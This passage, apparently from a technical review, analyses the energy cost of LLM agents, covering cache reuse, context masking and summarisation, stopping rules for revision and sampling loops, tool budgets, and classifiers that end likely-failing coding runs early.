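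The third cause is a lack of memory. Running requests and the stored text of idle agents share the same space, so when it fills up, the server deletes the least recently used data. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* measured how quickly an 8-billion-parameter model rebuilds a cache. At those speeds, reprocessing a 30,000-token history takes two to three seconds, while processing the 350 tokens that a typical turn adds takes less than a tenth of a second. Reprocessing slows every agent on the server, so more sessions are open at once and compete for the same memory.

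Kim and colleagues found that too little cache memory can sharply reduce throughput. When they reserved cache memory equal to 30% of the size of the model's weights, agents kept displacing one another's cached text, and the server handled 35% fewer Wikipedia questions per second than with memory equal to 200% of the weights. At 10%, it handled 86% fewer.

*MORTIS* (2026) describes systems that decide whether to keep, move or recompute the cache of an agent that is waiting for a tool. They either estimate how long the tool will take or compare the overhead of each option. In the *EfficientAgent* tests, moving the cache to ordinary memory shortened the runs on the RTX 3090 but lengthened every run on the H800 chips.

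A cache usually stays on one server or cluster, so a call sent elsewhere has to process its context from scratch. Moving work to a cleaner grid can therefore mean losing the cache, which a later section covers.

A company's choice of service can also affect how many prompt tokens it reuses from the cache. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) compares two periods at one company. Claude Opus served 99.3% of its prompt tokens from the cache, and an open model on the company's own server served 86.4%. If a cached token takes a tenth of the energy of a new one, the lower rate roughly doubles the energy per prompt token on the same hardware. The models and the work also differed, so the comparison does not show which service was more efficient.

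### Reusing answers, plans and tool results

Prefix caching still requires a model call. An answer cache can avoid the call by storing earlier questions with their answers and returning an old answer when a new question is similar enough. But it can return the wrong answer when two questions are worded almost identically, such as "What was the company's revenue in 2024?" and the same question about 2025.

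A correct match saves the energy of one answer, E. If a share w of matches are wrong and each takes energy L to put right later, the cache saves energy only when:

w × L < E

If correcting a mistake takes ten times the energy of answering the question, fewer than one match in ten can be wrong.

Answer caches suit agents badly because an agent's answer often depends on a file or web page that has changed. The plan may still be reusable. Zhang, Wornow and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Plan Caching*, store plans in four steps:

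1. A small model reduces the request to a keyword, such as "mean calculation".
2. If the keyword exactly matches a stored one, a small model adapts the stored plan to the new task.
3. If it does not, a large model writes a new plan.
4. After a successful run, the system removes names and numbers from the log and stores the plan that remains.

Across five benchmarks, this cut costs by an average of 50.31% and kept 96.61% of the accuracy achieved by always planning with the large model. Finding keywords and storing plans accounted for about 1% of the cost. The savings were measured in dollars, and most came from using Llama 3.1 8B in place of GPT-4o, so the energy saving depends on how much less energy the small model uses.

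Looser matching allowed more plans to be reused but led to more mistakes. On questions about company finances, exact matching reused a plan for 46% of requests, with 85.5% accuracy and a total cost of $1.86. When Zhang and colleagues accepted keywords that were only 60% similar, reuse rose to 64% and the total cost fell to $0.93, but accuracy fell to 77%. Even with the additional mistakes, looser matching cost less per correct answer.

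Sometimes a stored plan helps the small model only a little. On questions about research papers, the small model alone scored 53% for $0.21, plan caching scored 57% for $0.78, and the large model scored 58% for $2.14. A plan cache also starts empty and helps only when tasks recur. In the finance test, the share of requests that reused a plan rose from 14% after the first fifth of the questions to 48% by the end.

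Agents can also reuse a tool's result if the tool would return the same thing again. *TwinHash* (2026) found that, on top of prefix caching, this saved 19 to 46% of the energy for LATS and up to 81% for another tree-search agent, because separate branches often make the same tool call. For ReAct, which follows a single path, the saving was indistinguishable from zero.

### Deleting and summarising old text

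Tool output takes up most of a coding agent's history, and much of it is useless a few steps later. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) compared two ways to shorten this history on the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Masking replaces all but the last ten tool outputs with a short placeholder and keeps the agent's own reasoning and commands. Summarising uses a model to condense 21 turns at a time and leaves the last ten turns unchanged.

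The table gives the cost per bug and the share of bugs fixed.

| Model | Full history | Masking | Summarising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | $1.12, 17.0% | $0.55, 15.0% | $0.50, 16.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | $0.51, 23.0% | $0.46, 24.6% | $0.51, 24.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | $1.29, 53.4% | $0.61, 54.8% | $0.64, 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $0.41, 32.8% | $0.18, 35.6% | $0.24, 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | $0.56, 40.4% | $0.24, 36.4% | $0.25, 31.4% |

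Masking roughly halved the cost for four of the five models, and summarising did no better overall despite being more complicated. Most differences in the share of bugs fixed could be due to chance, but Gemini in thinking mode fixed significantly fewer bugs with either method.

Summaries also tended to make runs longer. Gemini without thinking averaged 52 turns with summaries and 44 with masking, possibly because a summary hides signs that the agent is stuck. Writing the summaries made up as much as 7% of the cost, because each one covers a different stretch of text and can reuse little from the cache. Lindenbauer and colleagues got the best results on a 50-bug sample by masking throughout and summarising only very long runs, which cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summarising alone.

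The number of outputs to keep depends on the agent. OpenHands keeps failed attempts in its history, and its performance fell drastically with the same ten-turn setting until the researchers kept more turns.

### Why trimming can waste energy

Masking conflicts with prefix caching because it changes text in the middle of the history. Each time another output drops out of the ten-turn window, the text no longer matches the cache from that point on, and the server has to process the whole window again. Masking therefore saves energy only when:

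tokens removed × c > tokens reprocessed × (1 − c)

If the last ten turns contain 15,000 tokens and a cached token takes a tenth of the energy of a new one, masking at every step saves energy only if it removes more than 135,000 tokens of old text. The threshold is higher with Cho's measured factors, where a cached token takes 4 to 8% of the energy of a new one. At the one-tenth ratio, rewriting the history once every ten calls would lower the threshold to roughly 13,500 tokens, since the server would reprocess the last ten turns a tenth as often.

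Shortening an agent's context can add to its cost because less of the input comes from the cache. In *ReFold*, masking lowered the share of input that came from the cache from 84% to 23%, and the lost cache accounted for 31% of the cost per task. In *Cache Engineering for Agents* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), keeping only the last 12 rounds of tool output cost 1.85 times as much as keeping the full history.

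Cho and colleagues measured GPU energy directly and found that keeping only the last five tool outputs increased it by 11 to 54% in all four combinations of model and agent system. The agents also fixed fewer bugs in every combination. The researchers attribute the increase to agents searching again for text they had lost, and so writing more. That can't be the whole explanation, because in one combination the agents wrote slightly less and still used 11% more energy. Losing cached computation probably accounts for much of the increase.

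Lindenbauer's team, by contrast, reports halved costs, but these are in dollars and so depend on how much of the full history the provider billed at the cached price. An operator with a well-used cache should trust the energy measurements more, and test masking before adopting it.

Newer systems try to shorten the history without losing the cache. *ReFold* rewrites the history only every third step, replacing repeated text with a reference and finished steps with a one-line note. The agent can restore any removed text. This cut token use by a factor of up to 2.5 and halved the memory each session needed, without reducing the number of tasks solved. Halving the memory lets twice as many agents share a chip, so it could save energy on a full server even if the tokens took almost no energy to process. *CADOC* (2026) waits until the expected savings justify rebuilding the cache before editing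 the history.

Fu and colleagues avoid rebuilding the cache altogether. Their server drops the keys and values of old tool output but keeps those of the later text, which may still carry some information from what was dropped. This cut costs by 27.7% and raised average scores by 1.7 points compared with ordinary summarising. It needs a modified server, so customers of a commercial model can use it only if the provider offers it.

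Users can shorten the context without repeatedly editing it by starting a new session for each task. In ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, the cached text per call grew 5.3-fold over a session but only 1.4-fold within a task, so most of it was left over from earlier tasks. Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that starting a new session for each task would have saved about 60% of the energy. The estimate relies on their high figure for the energy used to read cached text and assumes that the agent would not have to reread any files.

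### A search agent that keeps its history

In systems with several agents, keeping more history can save energy. Cho and colleagues designed the Librarian, a search agent, to stop the repeated file searches described earlier. It stays active for the whole task and retains what it has read. Before each request, it receives a list of the lines changed since the previous one, so it does not rely on outdated code. It replies with a file name and line numbers, and the program inserts the code, so the model does not have to generate it.

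The table shows GPU energy per bug on SWE-bench Verified for two multi-agent systems, HyperAgent and BOAD. The terse version uses only an instruction to all agents to write in a clipped style, with no Librarian.

| System and model | Original | With the Librarian | Terse |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperAgent, Qwen3.6-35B | 25.6 kJ | 22.7 kJ | 20.0 kJ |
| BOAD, Qwen3.6-35B | 17.5 kJ | 14.7 kJ | 14.8 kJ |
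| HyperAgent, Qwen3.6-27B | 121.8 kJ | 91.5 kJ | 79.4 kJ |
| BOAD, Qwen3.6-27B | 89.0 kJ | 71.8 kJ | 66.2 kJ |

The Librarian saved 11 to 25% of the energy here, and up to 30% on a newer set of bugs, while the success rate stayed about the same. The researchers then removed one feature at a time. Energy use rose most in HyperAgent when the Librarian had to write out the code it found, and most in BOAD when it could do more than look things up, so its memory was not the main reason for the savings.

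The instruction to write tersely saved more energy than the Librarian in three of the four cases, although success rates fell by up to 1.8 percentage points in three of them. Combining the two saved the most energy. Even so, a single agent with the 35-billion-parameter model used 10.3 kJ per bug, less than any multi-agent version. With the 27-billion-parameter model, it used 57.5 kJ, and only BOAD with both changes used less, at 51.2 kJ.

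## Deciding whether another round is worth its energy

Once an agent has an answer, it can return that answer, revise it or write a new one. A stopping rule makes this choice by weighing what another round is likely to add against the energy it will use. In experiments, such rules have cut tokens, samples or costs by roughly 15 to 40% with little measurable loss of quality. However, reducing the maximum number of rounds sometimes saves more, and a rule that calls a model to decide when to stop can use more energy than it saves.

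### The basic rule

Another round is worth its energy when:

expected gain in success × value of a success > energy of the round

One way to value another round is to multiply the increase in the chance of a right answer by the energy someone would otherwise use to correct a wrong one. If a correction takes 50 Wh and the round raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points, the round is worth running if it uses less than 5 Wh. The same rule applies to revising the answer and to sampling a new one, and the agent should choose whichever raises that chance more per watt-hour.

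Dividing a round's energy by its gain gives the energy per additional correct answer. For the easier set of 100 MATH problems that Ruf and colleagues gave to GPT-4.1-mini, the figures are:

| Call added | Extra energy per problem | Change in problems solved | Energy per additional correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.22 Wh | +8 | 2.75 Wh |
| Third | 0.18 Wh | +7 | 2.6 Wh |
| Fourth | 0.21 Wh | −4 | No gain |
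| Fifth | 0.21 Wh | +2 | 10.5 Wh |

If a person would spend ten minutes on a 30-watt laptop redoing each wrong answer, using 5 Wh, the second and third calls are worthwhile. It is worth stopping there, because the fourth call lowers accuracy and the fifth recovers only half of the loss. On the harder set, the third call used about 7.3 Wh per additional correct answer, more than the 5 Wh needed to redo one, so it is worth stopping after two calls.

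The sampling error is wide, with 95% intervals of 35 to 54% for one call and 42 to 62% for two. The gain of 15 problems from one call to three is well supported, but how much of it came from the second call and how much from the third is uncertain. If the second call really added only four correct answers, each would take 5.5 Wh, and that call would fail the rule.

These are also averages over all 100 problems. Some answers were correct after one call, while others were still wrong after five. A good stopping rule has to distinguish these cases while the loop is running.

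### When gains arrive late

Looking only one round ahead can stop a loop too soon. Suppose a coding agent has to reorganise a program before it can fix a bug. Each round uses 5 Wh, and a working program is worth 100 Wh. The reorganisation raises the chance of success by only 2 percentage points, which is worth 2 Wh, so the basic rule ends the loop there. But the next round would have added 20 points. Together the two rounds use 10 Wh and are worth 22 Wh.

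The remedy is to work backwards from the last round allowed. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, define the value of the current answer as the larger of two amounts:

- what the answer is worth if the agent accepts it now
- the expected value after one more round, minus the cost of that round

In the last round, the agent can only accept its work, so the value of that round is known. Working backward from it gives the value of each earlier round in turn, back to the first.

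The decision is much simpler if the loop always keeps its best answer and each round gains less as the answer improves. Hammar and colleagues prove that the best policy is then to accept the first answer whose score reaches a threshold, using the same threshold in every round. Looking one round ahead is enough, because if the next round isn't worth its energy, no later round will be either.

### Limits on rounds

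The other policies differ mainly in what they need to know before they can stop.

| Policy | The loop stops when | Fewest answers needed | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | It has run a set number of rounds | One | None |
| Agreement | Enough answers match | Two | Comparing the answers |
| Stated confidence | The model reports enough confidence | One | A few more output tokens |
| Measured confidence | The model's token probabilities are high enough | One | Almost none |
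| Budget | It has used its tokens, tool calls or energy | One | Counting |
| Threshold | An answer's score is high enough | One | Scoring every answer |

A fixed limit on rounds is the most common policy and the easiest to apply. It also limits the number of turns, which is the main source of cost. *TurnCost* (2026) studied two coding-agent systems and two models and found that the number of turns explained 84% of the variation in the logarithm of a run's cost, while the length of tool outputs explained 4%. Removing an unnecessary turn also means the model doesn't reread it in every later turn.

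Setting the step limit too high mostly lengthens the slowest runs without making the agent more accurate. Kim and colleagues found this when they raised the limit from 3 to 25 for ReAct agents answering the Wikipedia questions.

An operator can also base the limit on past runs. *EET* (2026) describes a rule by Gao and Peng that stops a coding agent at the 25th percentile of earlier turn counts, with one extension to the median. If a quarter of past runs finished within 20 turns and half within 35, the agent gets 20 turns, with one extension of 15. Half of the past runs took more than 35 turns, so the rule can preserve accuracy only if many of their later turns were unnecessary.

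*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) compared stopping rules directly and found that a low limit on the number of rounds did best. A writer and a critic, both Llama 3.1 8B, worked for six rounds on each of 60 questions that required facts from several passages. Shrivastava recorded all the drafts once and then applied each stopping rule to them. Llama 3.1 8B also scored the quality of the drafts from 0 to 1.

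| Rule | Average rounds | Tokens, compared with six rounds | Change in quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 1 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Three rounds | 3 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Stop when the drafts stop changing | 3.9 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Stop when the critic approves | 6 | 0% | 0 |
| All signals, with every draft scored | 2.4 | +129% | −0.004 |

None of the quality changes was statistically significant. The rule that compares drafts saved 38% of the tokens, but stopping after three rounds saved more, and the first draft was as good as any later one. The questions had short answers, so a long report might benefit more from revision.

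Shrivastava also calculated that choosing each question's highest-scoring draft would raise the quality score by 0.115, and suggests that finding the best round is the harder problem. Some of that gain must come from noise, since the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate quality.

### Stopping when answers agree

Majority voting usually takes a fixed number of samples, even when the first few all agree. *Let's Sample Step by Step* (2023) introduced a rule that checks after each sample whether the leading answer is likely to win, and stops sampling if it is. The rule needed an average of 3.3 times fewer samples than fixed voting, and up to 7.9 times fewer in some cases.

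The check uses only the number of votes for the two most common answers. As *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) explains, it starts by treating every possible share for the leader as equally likely, and then updates on the votes. If all n answers so far agree:

chance that the leader stays ahead = 1 − 0.5ⁿ⁺¹

Three matching answers give 93.8% confidence and four give 96.9%, so a rule that requires 95% stops after four. If one answer differs, the most common answer needs six votes to reach 95%, which takes seven samples in total.

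Voting takes many more samples when the two leading answers are close. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) cites theoretical work in which the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between them, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number. If a reliable verifier picks the best answer instead, halving the gap only doubles it.

Later methods use information beyond the vote counts. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) lists one that stops when all recent answers agree, one that also uses the model's confidence in each answer, and others that share a budget across questions and give more samples to the uncertain ones. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* has the model solve a problem once in words and once by writing a program. These two approaches are less likely to make the same mistake, so the loop can stop after two samples if the answers match.

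A rule that stops when answers agree needs at least two answers. It uses less energy than a large vote, but about twice as much as a single answer, even on the easiest question. Matching answers can also share the same mistake.

### Stopping on confidence

A model's stated confidence can be useless for deciding when to stop. In *Training-Free Inference-Time Self-Reflection and Cost-Bounded Early Stopping*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash to rate its confidence in its answers to 100 varied reasoning questions. They tried stopping the loop once confidence reached 60, 70, 80 or 90%. At every threshold, the loop stopped after the first answer on every question, although only 77 to 81% of the answers were right.

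A written verdict was more useful. A second call criticised the answer and either confirmed it or proposed a revision, with at most three calls in all. The table compares this method with fixed numbers of samples and revisions on 500 questions of each type.

| Method | Tokens per question | Varied reasoning | School mathematics | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 890 | 73.8% | 93.6% | 26.2% |
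| Vote among three answers | 2,670 | 74.5% | 96.8% | 35.6% |
| Revision, always three calls | 2,650 | 71.2% | 97.0% | 36.8% |
| Revision until confirmed | 1,050 | 74.0% | 97.8% | 40.4% |

Stopping based on the verdict used about 60% fewer tokens than always making three calls, and was more accurate on all three sets. The real saving is probably smaller, because the token counts seem to leave out rereading earlier drafts. Three calls of revision reportedly used no more tokens than three separate answers. The 26.2% accuracy for a single answer is also very low for a recent model, and some of the gain may come from reformatting answers that were already right.

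The model's verdict seems poorly calibrated from the figures Yu's team reports, though the team calls it well calibrated. On the varied reasoning questions, the model confirmed 84% of its first answers, and 81% of those were right, compared with 74% of all first answers. It also confirmed about 62% of its wrong answers, so the loop stopped early mostly because the model approves most answers, including wrong ones. Shrivastava's critic had the opposite problem and never stopped the loop.

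Token probabilities give a measure of confidence that doesn't depend on the model's own report. As a model writes, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a large lead for the chosen token suggests high confidence. In *TASR* (2026), an agent reads one more passage per round, for up to five rounds, and stops when its answer repeats and the lead of the answer's first token passes a threshold. The researchers first adjusted the confidence scale using questions with known answers. The model already computes these probabilities when it writes the answer, so this check uses almost no extra energy.

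### Budgets

A budget limits how much an agent may use but lets the agent decide how to use it. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets a maximum number of calls to each of two tools, web search and page browsing. Its Budget Tracker adds a note after every tool result with the number of calls used and left. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of questions that require persistent web research. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

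| Agent | Calls allowed per tool | Correct | Cost per question | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tracker | 10 | 10.3% | 5.2¢ | 50¢ |
| Without the tracker | 30 | 10.5% | 8.0¢ | 76¢ |
| Without the tracker | 100 | 12.6% | 9.9¢ | 79¢ |
| With the tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 6.8¢ | 53¢ |

With the tracker and a budget of 10 calls, the agent matched the accuracy of a plain agent with a budget of 100 and cost 31% less. But the plain agent with a budget of 10 cost even less per correct answer. The tracker helped the agent use its budget better, partly by getting it to make more of the 10 calls. These costs include fees for the tools, so they are only a rough guide to energy.

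Telling an agent that it has a large budget may well raise its energy use. The tracker's note includes an instruction to make the best use of resources, and without the note an agent allowed 100 searches made only 14. In a fuller version of the system, the agent checks each answer it proposes. Accuracy was 18.7% when the agent stopped at the first answer that passed, and 24.6% when it used the remaining budget on further attempts. An operator who wants to save energy should present the budget as a limit, not as an amount to use up.

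A budget in watt-hours would limit energy use more directly, but the conversion from tokens to energy is uncertain. The median coding call described earlier uses about 25 Wh by Yan and colleagues' token factors, so a budget of 100 Wh would allow four such calls. The same budget would allow about 18 by Couch's factors. Until companies publish metered energy figures, a budget for each type of token is easier to enforce, and the operator can convert it to energy later.

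### Thresholds for sampling again

When a program can score each answer, it can work out in advance what score is good enough. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, use a classic problem called Pandora's box. Each box holds an unknown prize and costs something to open, and the player may keep the best prize found so far. The player should stop once the best prize reaches a threshold t, set so that:

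average amount by which a new prize exceeds t = cost of opening a box

Scores below the threshold t count as zero in the average excess. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a perfect answer is worth 100 Wh, and each sample uses 2 Wh, or 0.02 of that value. The average excess is (1 − t)² ÷ 2, which equals the 0.02 each sample uses when t is 0.8. The program should therefore accept the first answer that scores at least 0.8, which takes five samples on average. If each sample used 0.5 Wh, the threshold would rise to 0.9 and the average number of samples to ten.

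In practice, nobody knows the spread of scores for a new prompt. Kalayci and colleagues' program takes a minimum number of samples, fits a curve to the scores above the median, and uses the curve to set a cautiously high threshold. It updates the curve and threshold after each further sample, and stops when the best answer's score passes the threshold.

In tests on 200 chat prompts with four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the method matched the quality of drawing a fixed number of samples while using 15 to 35% fewer. It saved the most when the quality target was strict. Another model scored the quality, so the result may not carry over to tasks with a right answer. The energy used for scoring would also reduce the saving a little.

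Hammar's team tested its threshold for revisions on programs that had to run fast and use little memory. A program that failed its tests scored zero. They set the threshold using 50 tasks and tried it on 50 others, with up to ten revisions each. The threshold gave more value after costs than any fixed limit from one to six rounds, for all three models and at all four values they placed on quality. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds.

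Their rounds all use about the same amount of energy, but an agent's later rounds use more because its history grows. The agent should therefore accept a lower score as the run goes on.

### Stopping when the tests pass

Coding agents often carry on past a natural stopping point. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studied about 6,000 runs by eight open models on SWE-bench Verified. Qwen3.6-27B ran an average of 18 more commands after its own tests first passed. This later work made up 42% of the cost of those runs in one agent system, mini-SWE-agent, and 66% in another, SWE-agent. With mini-SWE-agent, in 80 to 87% of cases, the model then submitted the patch it already had.

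The researchers tried a rule that stops the agent when the tests pass twice on the same patch. In 386 new runs, the rule cut the cost by 23% and lowered the share of bugs fixed by 1.0 percentage point. They had planned to accept a loss of up to 2 points, but the data could not rule out a larger one.

If an average run uses 100 Wh and energy falls in proportion to cost, the rule saves 2,300 Wh for each additional bug left unfixed. Stopping is then better unless fixing a bug is worth more than 2,300 Wh. If the true loss is 3 percentage points, the break-even value falls to about 770 Wh.

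Whether stopping is safe depends on the agent. Yang and colleagues break down the loss as follows:

loss in success = share of runs stopped × share of those in which the patch would have changed × net share of changes that repair it

Stopping early lost 2.8 points in SWE-agent, where the patch would have changed in 40% of the stopped runs had they continued, and 0.3 points in mini-SWE-agent, where it would have changed in 10%. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, stopping early helped because later changes broke more patches than they repaired.

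An operator can measure the saving and the first two shares from ordinary logs, without knowing which patches were correct. Replaying recorded runs is also a precise way to test a rule. Comparing early stopping with the full run on the same recordings took 56 tasks to detect a change of 2 points, while separate runs would have required about 1,200. Replay works only for rules that end a run or choose an earlier patch, because a new instruction would change what the agent does.

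Agents can also learn to stop on their own. The researchers trained Qwen on its own runs, each cut off once the tests had passed twice. On new tasks, the trained model cost 30% less and the share of bugs it fixed fell by 1.2 percentage points, though the true loss is again uncertain.

### The energy of the check

A stopping rule can use more energy than it saves. In Shrivastava's comparison, the version that scored every draft stopped after 2.4 rounds on average but used 129% more tokens than running all six rounds, because a judge had to read each draft and rate it in four ways.

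Even a short self-assessment takes a noticeable amount of energy when the history is long. Suppose the model rereads 10,000 tokens and writes 100 on whether to continue. By Yan and colleagues' factors, this uses about 2.9 Wh if the server has cached the history and about 19 Wh if it hasn't. A revision round that reads the same cached history plus 500 new tokens and writes 1,000 uses about 13 Wh. The uncached check uses more energy than that round, and the cached check has to prevent more than a fifth of such rounds to save any energy, even if it never makes a mistake.

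The check uses about 0.10 Wh with a cache and 0.19 Wh without, compared with 0.98 Wh for the round, by the factors Cho's team fitted to measured GPU energy. Even the uncached check therefore saves energy if it prevents more than a fifth of the rounds. Nearly all of the cached check's energy goes into writing the 100 tokens, so asking for a one-word verdict would cut the check's energy by more than 90%. The same change would save only about a third by Yan's factors.

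## Ending runs that are likely to fail

Many agent runs never produce a correct answer, and these can use most of an agent's energy. *AgentStop* (Pham, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) measured the energy used by a coding agent running the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B on a laptop as it attempted the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. The agent fixed 94 bugs, using an average of 1.47 Wh on each, and failed on the other 406, using an average of 3.00 Wh on each. Failed runs therefore used about 90% of the energy. Including those runs, the agent used 14.4 Wh per bug fixed, almost ten times the energy of a successful run.

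A program that detected and stopped failing runs early could save much of the energy they waste, but it would have to predict failure before the agent has produced anything to test.

### What a wrong prediction costs

Such a program can make two mistakes. A false continue lets a failing run carry on, which wastes only the energy used by the check compared with having no predictor. A false abort stops a run that would have succeeded. If the predictor stops an average successful run on the laptop halfway, it saves 0.73 Wh but wastes the 0.73 Wh already used. If the user then repeats the task, fixing the bug takes 2.2 Wh instead of 1.47 Wh.

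Pham and colleagues count the energy used by failed runs, wrongly stopped runs and the predictor as waste. By this measure, stopping more runs can increase waste. On web research questions, the savings shrank again when the threshold for stopping was too aggressive.

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, derive a break-even rule for the cost of each solved task. The same rule works for energy:

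new energy per success ÷ old energy per success = (1 − g + m) ÷ (1 − r)

Stopping runs early lowers the energy used per successful run only when g > m + r, where g is the share of total energy that stopping avoids, m is the share of the same total that the checks use, and r is the share of would-be successful runs that the predictor stops. For example, a predictor that stops 5% of the runs that would have succeeded must avoid more than 5% of the total energy plus whatever its checks use.

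An early error is a poor reason to end a run. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports that 71% of successful coding runs recovered from at least one error. Whether the agent responds to errors is more informative. Agents responded to at least one error signal in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs before recovery became impossible.

### A small classifier on a laptop

AgentStop is a classifier that uses information the model already produces as it writes. For each step, it takes the ten lowest token probabilities, the number of tokens written, and how much of the text repeats the previous step. Low probabilities suggest that the model is uncertain, and repetition suggests that it is stuck in a loop.

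The classifier combines many small decision trees. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no tests on these numbers, trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. The classifier checks a run once, after a chosen step, and either stops it or lets it continue. A check uses less than 0.01 mWh, about a 300,000th of the energy of a failed coding run.

Pham and colleagues logged the laptop's power ten times a second during complete runs and calculated what would have happened if AgentStop had ended some of them early. On the coding tasks, a check after step 5 would have cut wasted energy by 18 to 19% and lost less than 5% of the successes. If 5% of the successes were lost, total energy would fall by about a sixth and energy per fixed bug by roughly 13%.

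These savings came from a fairly weak predictor. Given one failed and one successful run, it rated the failed run as more likely to fail about 60 to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

On FRAMES, a set of questions that require several web pages, AgentStop cut wasted energy from 89.5 to 69.8 Wh and lost 1.6% of successes. Telling the agent to keep its reasoning concise cut wasted energy to 73.8 Wh and lost 3.3% of successes. The instruction needs no training data, so it is worth trying first.

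With Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model, the classifier did no better than random guessing, and AgentStop did not beat simple baselines such as stopping runs at random. The small model's token probabilities looked much the same in failed and successful runs. Pham and colleagues suspect that the larger model's probabilities reflect its confidence more clearly.

It is also unclear how much of a coding run's energy is left to save after the first ten steps. The paper puts those steps' share at nearly 60% in the text and 80% in a figure caption. Both percentages exclude energy used after step 60, because no run succeeded beyond that point. A simple limit of 60 steps would have saved that energy without losing any fixes.

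### Agents that usually succeed

The laptop agent failed on four bugs out of five, and a better agent leaves less to save. If q is the share of runs that succeed and a failed run uses k times the energy of a successful one, then:

failed runs' share of energy = (1 − q) × k ÷ [(1 − q) × k + q]

On the laptop, k was about 2. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), the median failed run used 2.2 times as many input tokens as the median completed run. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that failed repairs cost 1.3 to 5.4 times as much as successful ones, depending on the coding agent. The table shows the share of energy used by failed runs across that range.

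| Tasks solved | k = 1.3 | k = 2 | k = 5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84% | 89% | 96% |
| 50% | 57% | 67% | 84% |
| 80% | 25% | 33% | 57% |
| 95% | 6% | 10% | 22% |

Even a perfect predictor that stopped every failing run at the start could save no more than this. A realistic predictor might stop 30% of failing runs halfway through. With k at 2, that would save about 13% of all energy for an agent that solves 20% of its tasks, but only 5% for one that solves 80%. In the second case, losing 5% of the successes would cancel the saving.

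*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested early stopping on stronger agents. Its monitor, FailFast, is a language model with 0.6 billion parameters that reads the bug report and the last eight steps. The paper compared FailFast with a version of AgentStop that checks repeatedly and a rule that only counts steps. The table shows the share of tokens each method saved on SWE-bench Verified when it was set to stop 5% of the runs that would have succeeded.

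| Agent's model | Bugs fixed | FailFast | AgentStop | Step count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48% | 15.7% | 10.2% | 10.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 62% | 14.6% | 10.3% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 67% | 20.4% | 12.5% | 11.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67% | 16.0% | Not possible | 12.0% |

AgentStop could not run on Gemini because Google's service does not provide token probabilities. On the other three models, it did about as well as counting steps. The original evaluation of AgentStop did not compare it with a step count, so part of its advantage over random stopping may come from detecting that a run is unusually long.

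FailFast adds an estimated 0.1 to 0.6% to the agent's computation. Wang and Lyu's team infers energy and carbon savings of 14.5 to 20.3% for the three open models, but measured neither. FailFast reduces Qwen3.6-27B's token use by 20.4%, but it also ends some runs that would have succeeded, so the saving per fixed bug is about 16%.

Liang and colleagues report less encouraging results. StopLoss averages the scores of five small models that read the last three steps, and it checks the run at step 5 and every three steps after that. They set its threshold so that it would stop at most 5% of a sample of successful runs, then tested it on two newer agents.

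| Benchmark and agent | Solved without stopping | Failures stopped | Successes lost | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 72% | 5.0% | 1.0% | −4.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 0% | 0% | +0.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 68% | 43.5% | 27.8% | −24.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 19.8% | 8.4% | −30.6% |

On SWE-bench Verified, StopLoss saved little or nothing. FailFast probably did better there because its training data came from other bugs in the same collection, whereas StopLoss's came from a different collection. A company whose new tasks resemble its old ones might get results closer to FailFast's.

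The third row also shows why cost per solved task is not enough to judge a predictor. StopLoss lowered that cost by 24%, but it ended 40 of the 144 runs that would have succeeded, a loss few companies would accept for work they need done.

Using a large model as the predictor usually cost more than it saved. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 5 predicted failures better than any other system in the study and avoided 16% of Sonnet's running cost. But its checks cost 45% as much as the runs themselves, so the cost per solved task rose by a third. These figures use list prices, with cached input charged at the full rate, so the energy ratio could differ.

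### Reading the model's internal activations

In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) look for signs of failure in the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes for every token. After each action, they take one layer's activations at the action's last token. A probe then computes a weighted sum of these numbers to give a failure score.

They tested three models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on TextCraft, a text-based crafting game, and WebShop, a simulated shop. After the agent's first action, the probe often predicted failure, even though the agent's visible behaviour revealed almost nothing about whether it would fail. The probe also worked for Qwen3-1.7B, the model on which AgentStop failed, although the two methods were tested on different tasks.

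The program can stop a run after any of the first six actions, and a successful run has to survive every check. If two checks each pass 98% of successful runs, together they pass 98% when both reject the same runs, but only 96% when they reject different ones. The researchers therefore set a target for recall, the share of successful runs that survive all the checks, and calibrate the whole series in four steps:

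1. They train the probes on recorded runs and always score a task with a probe that has not seen it.
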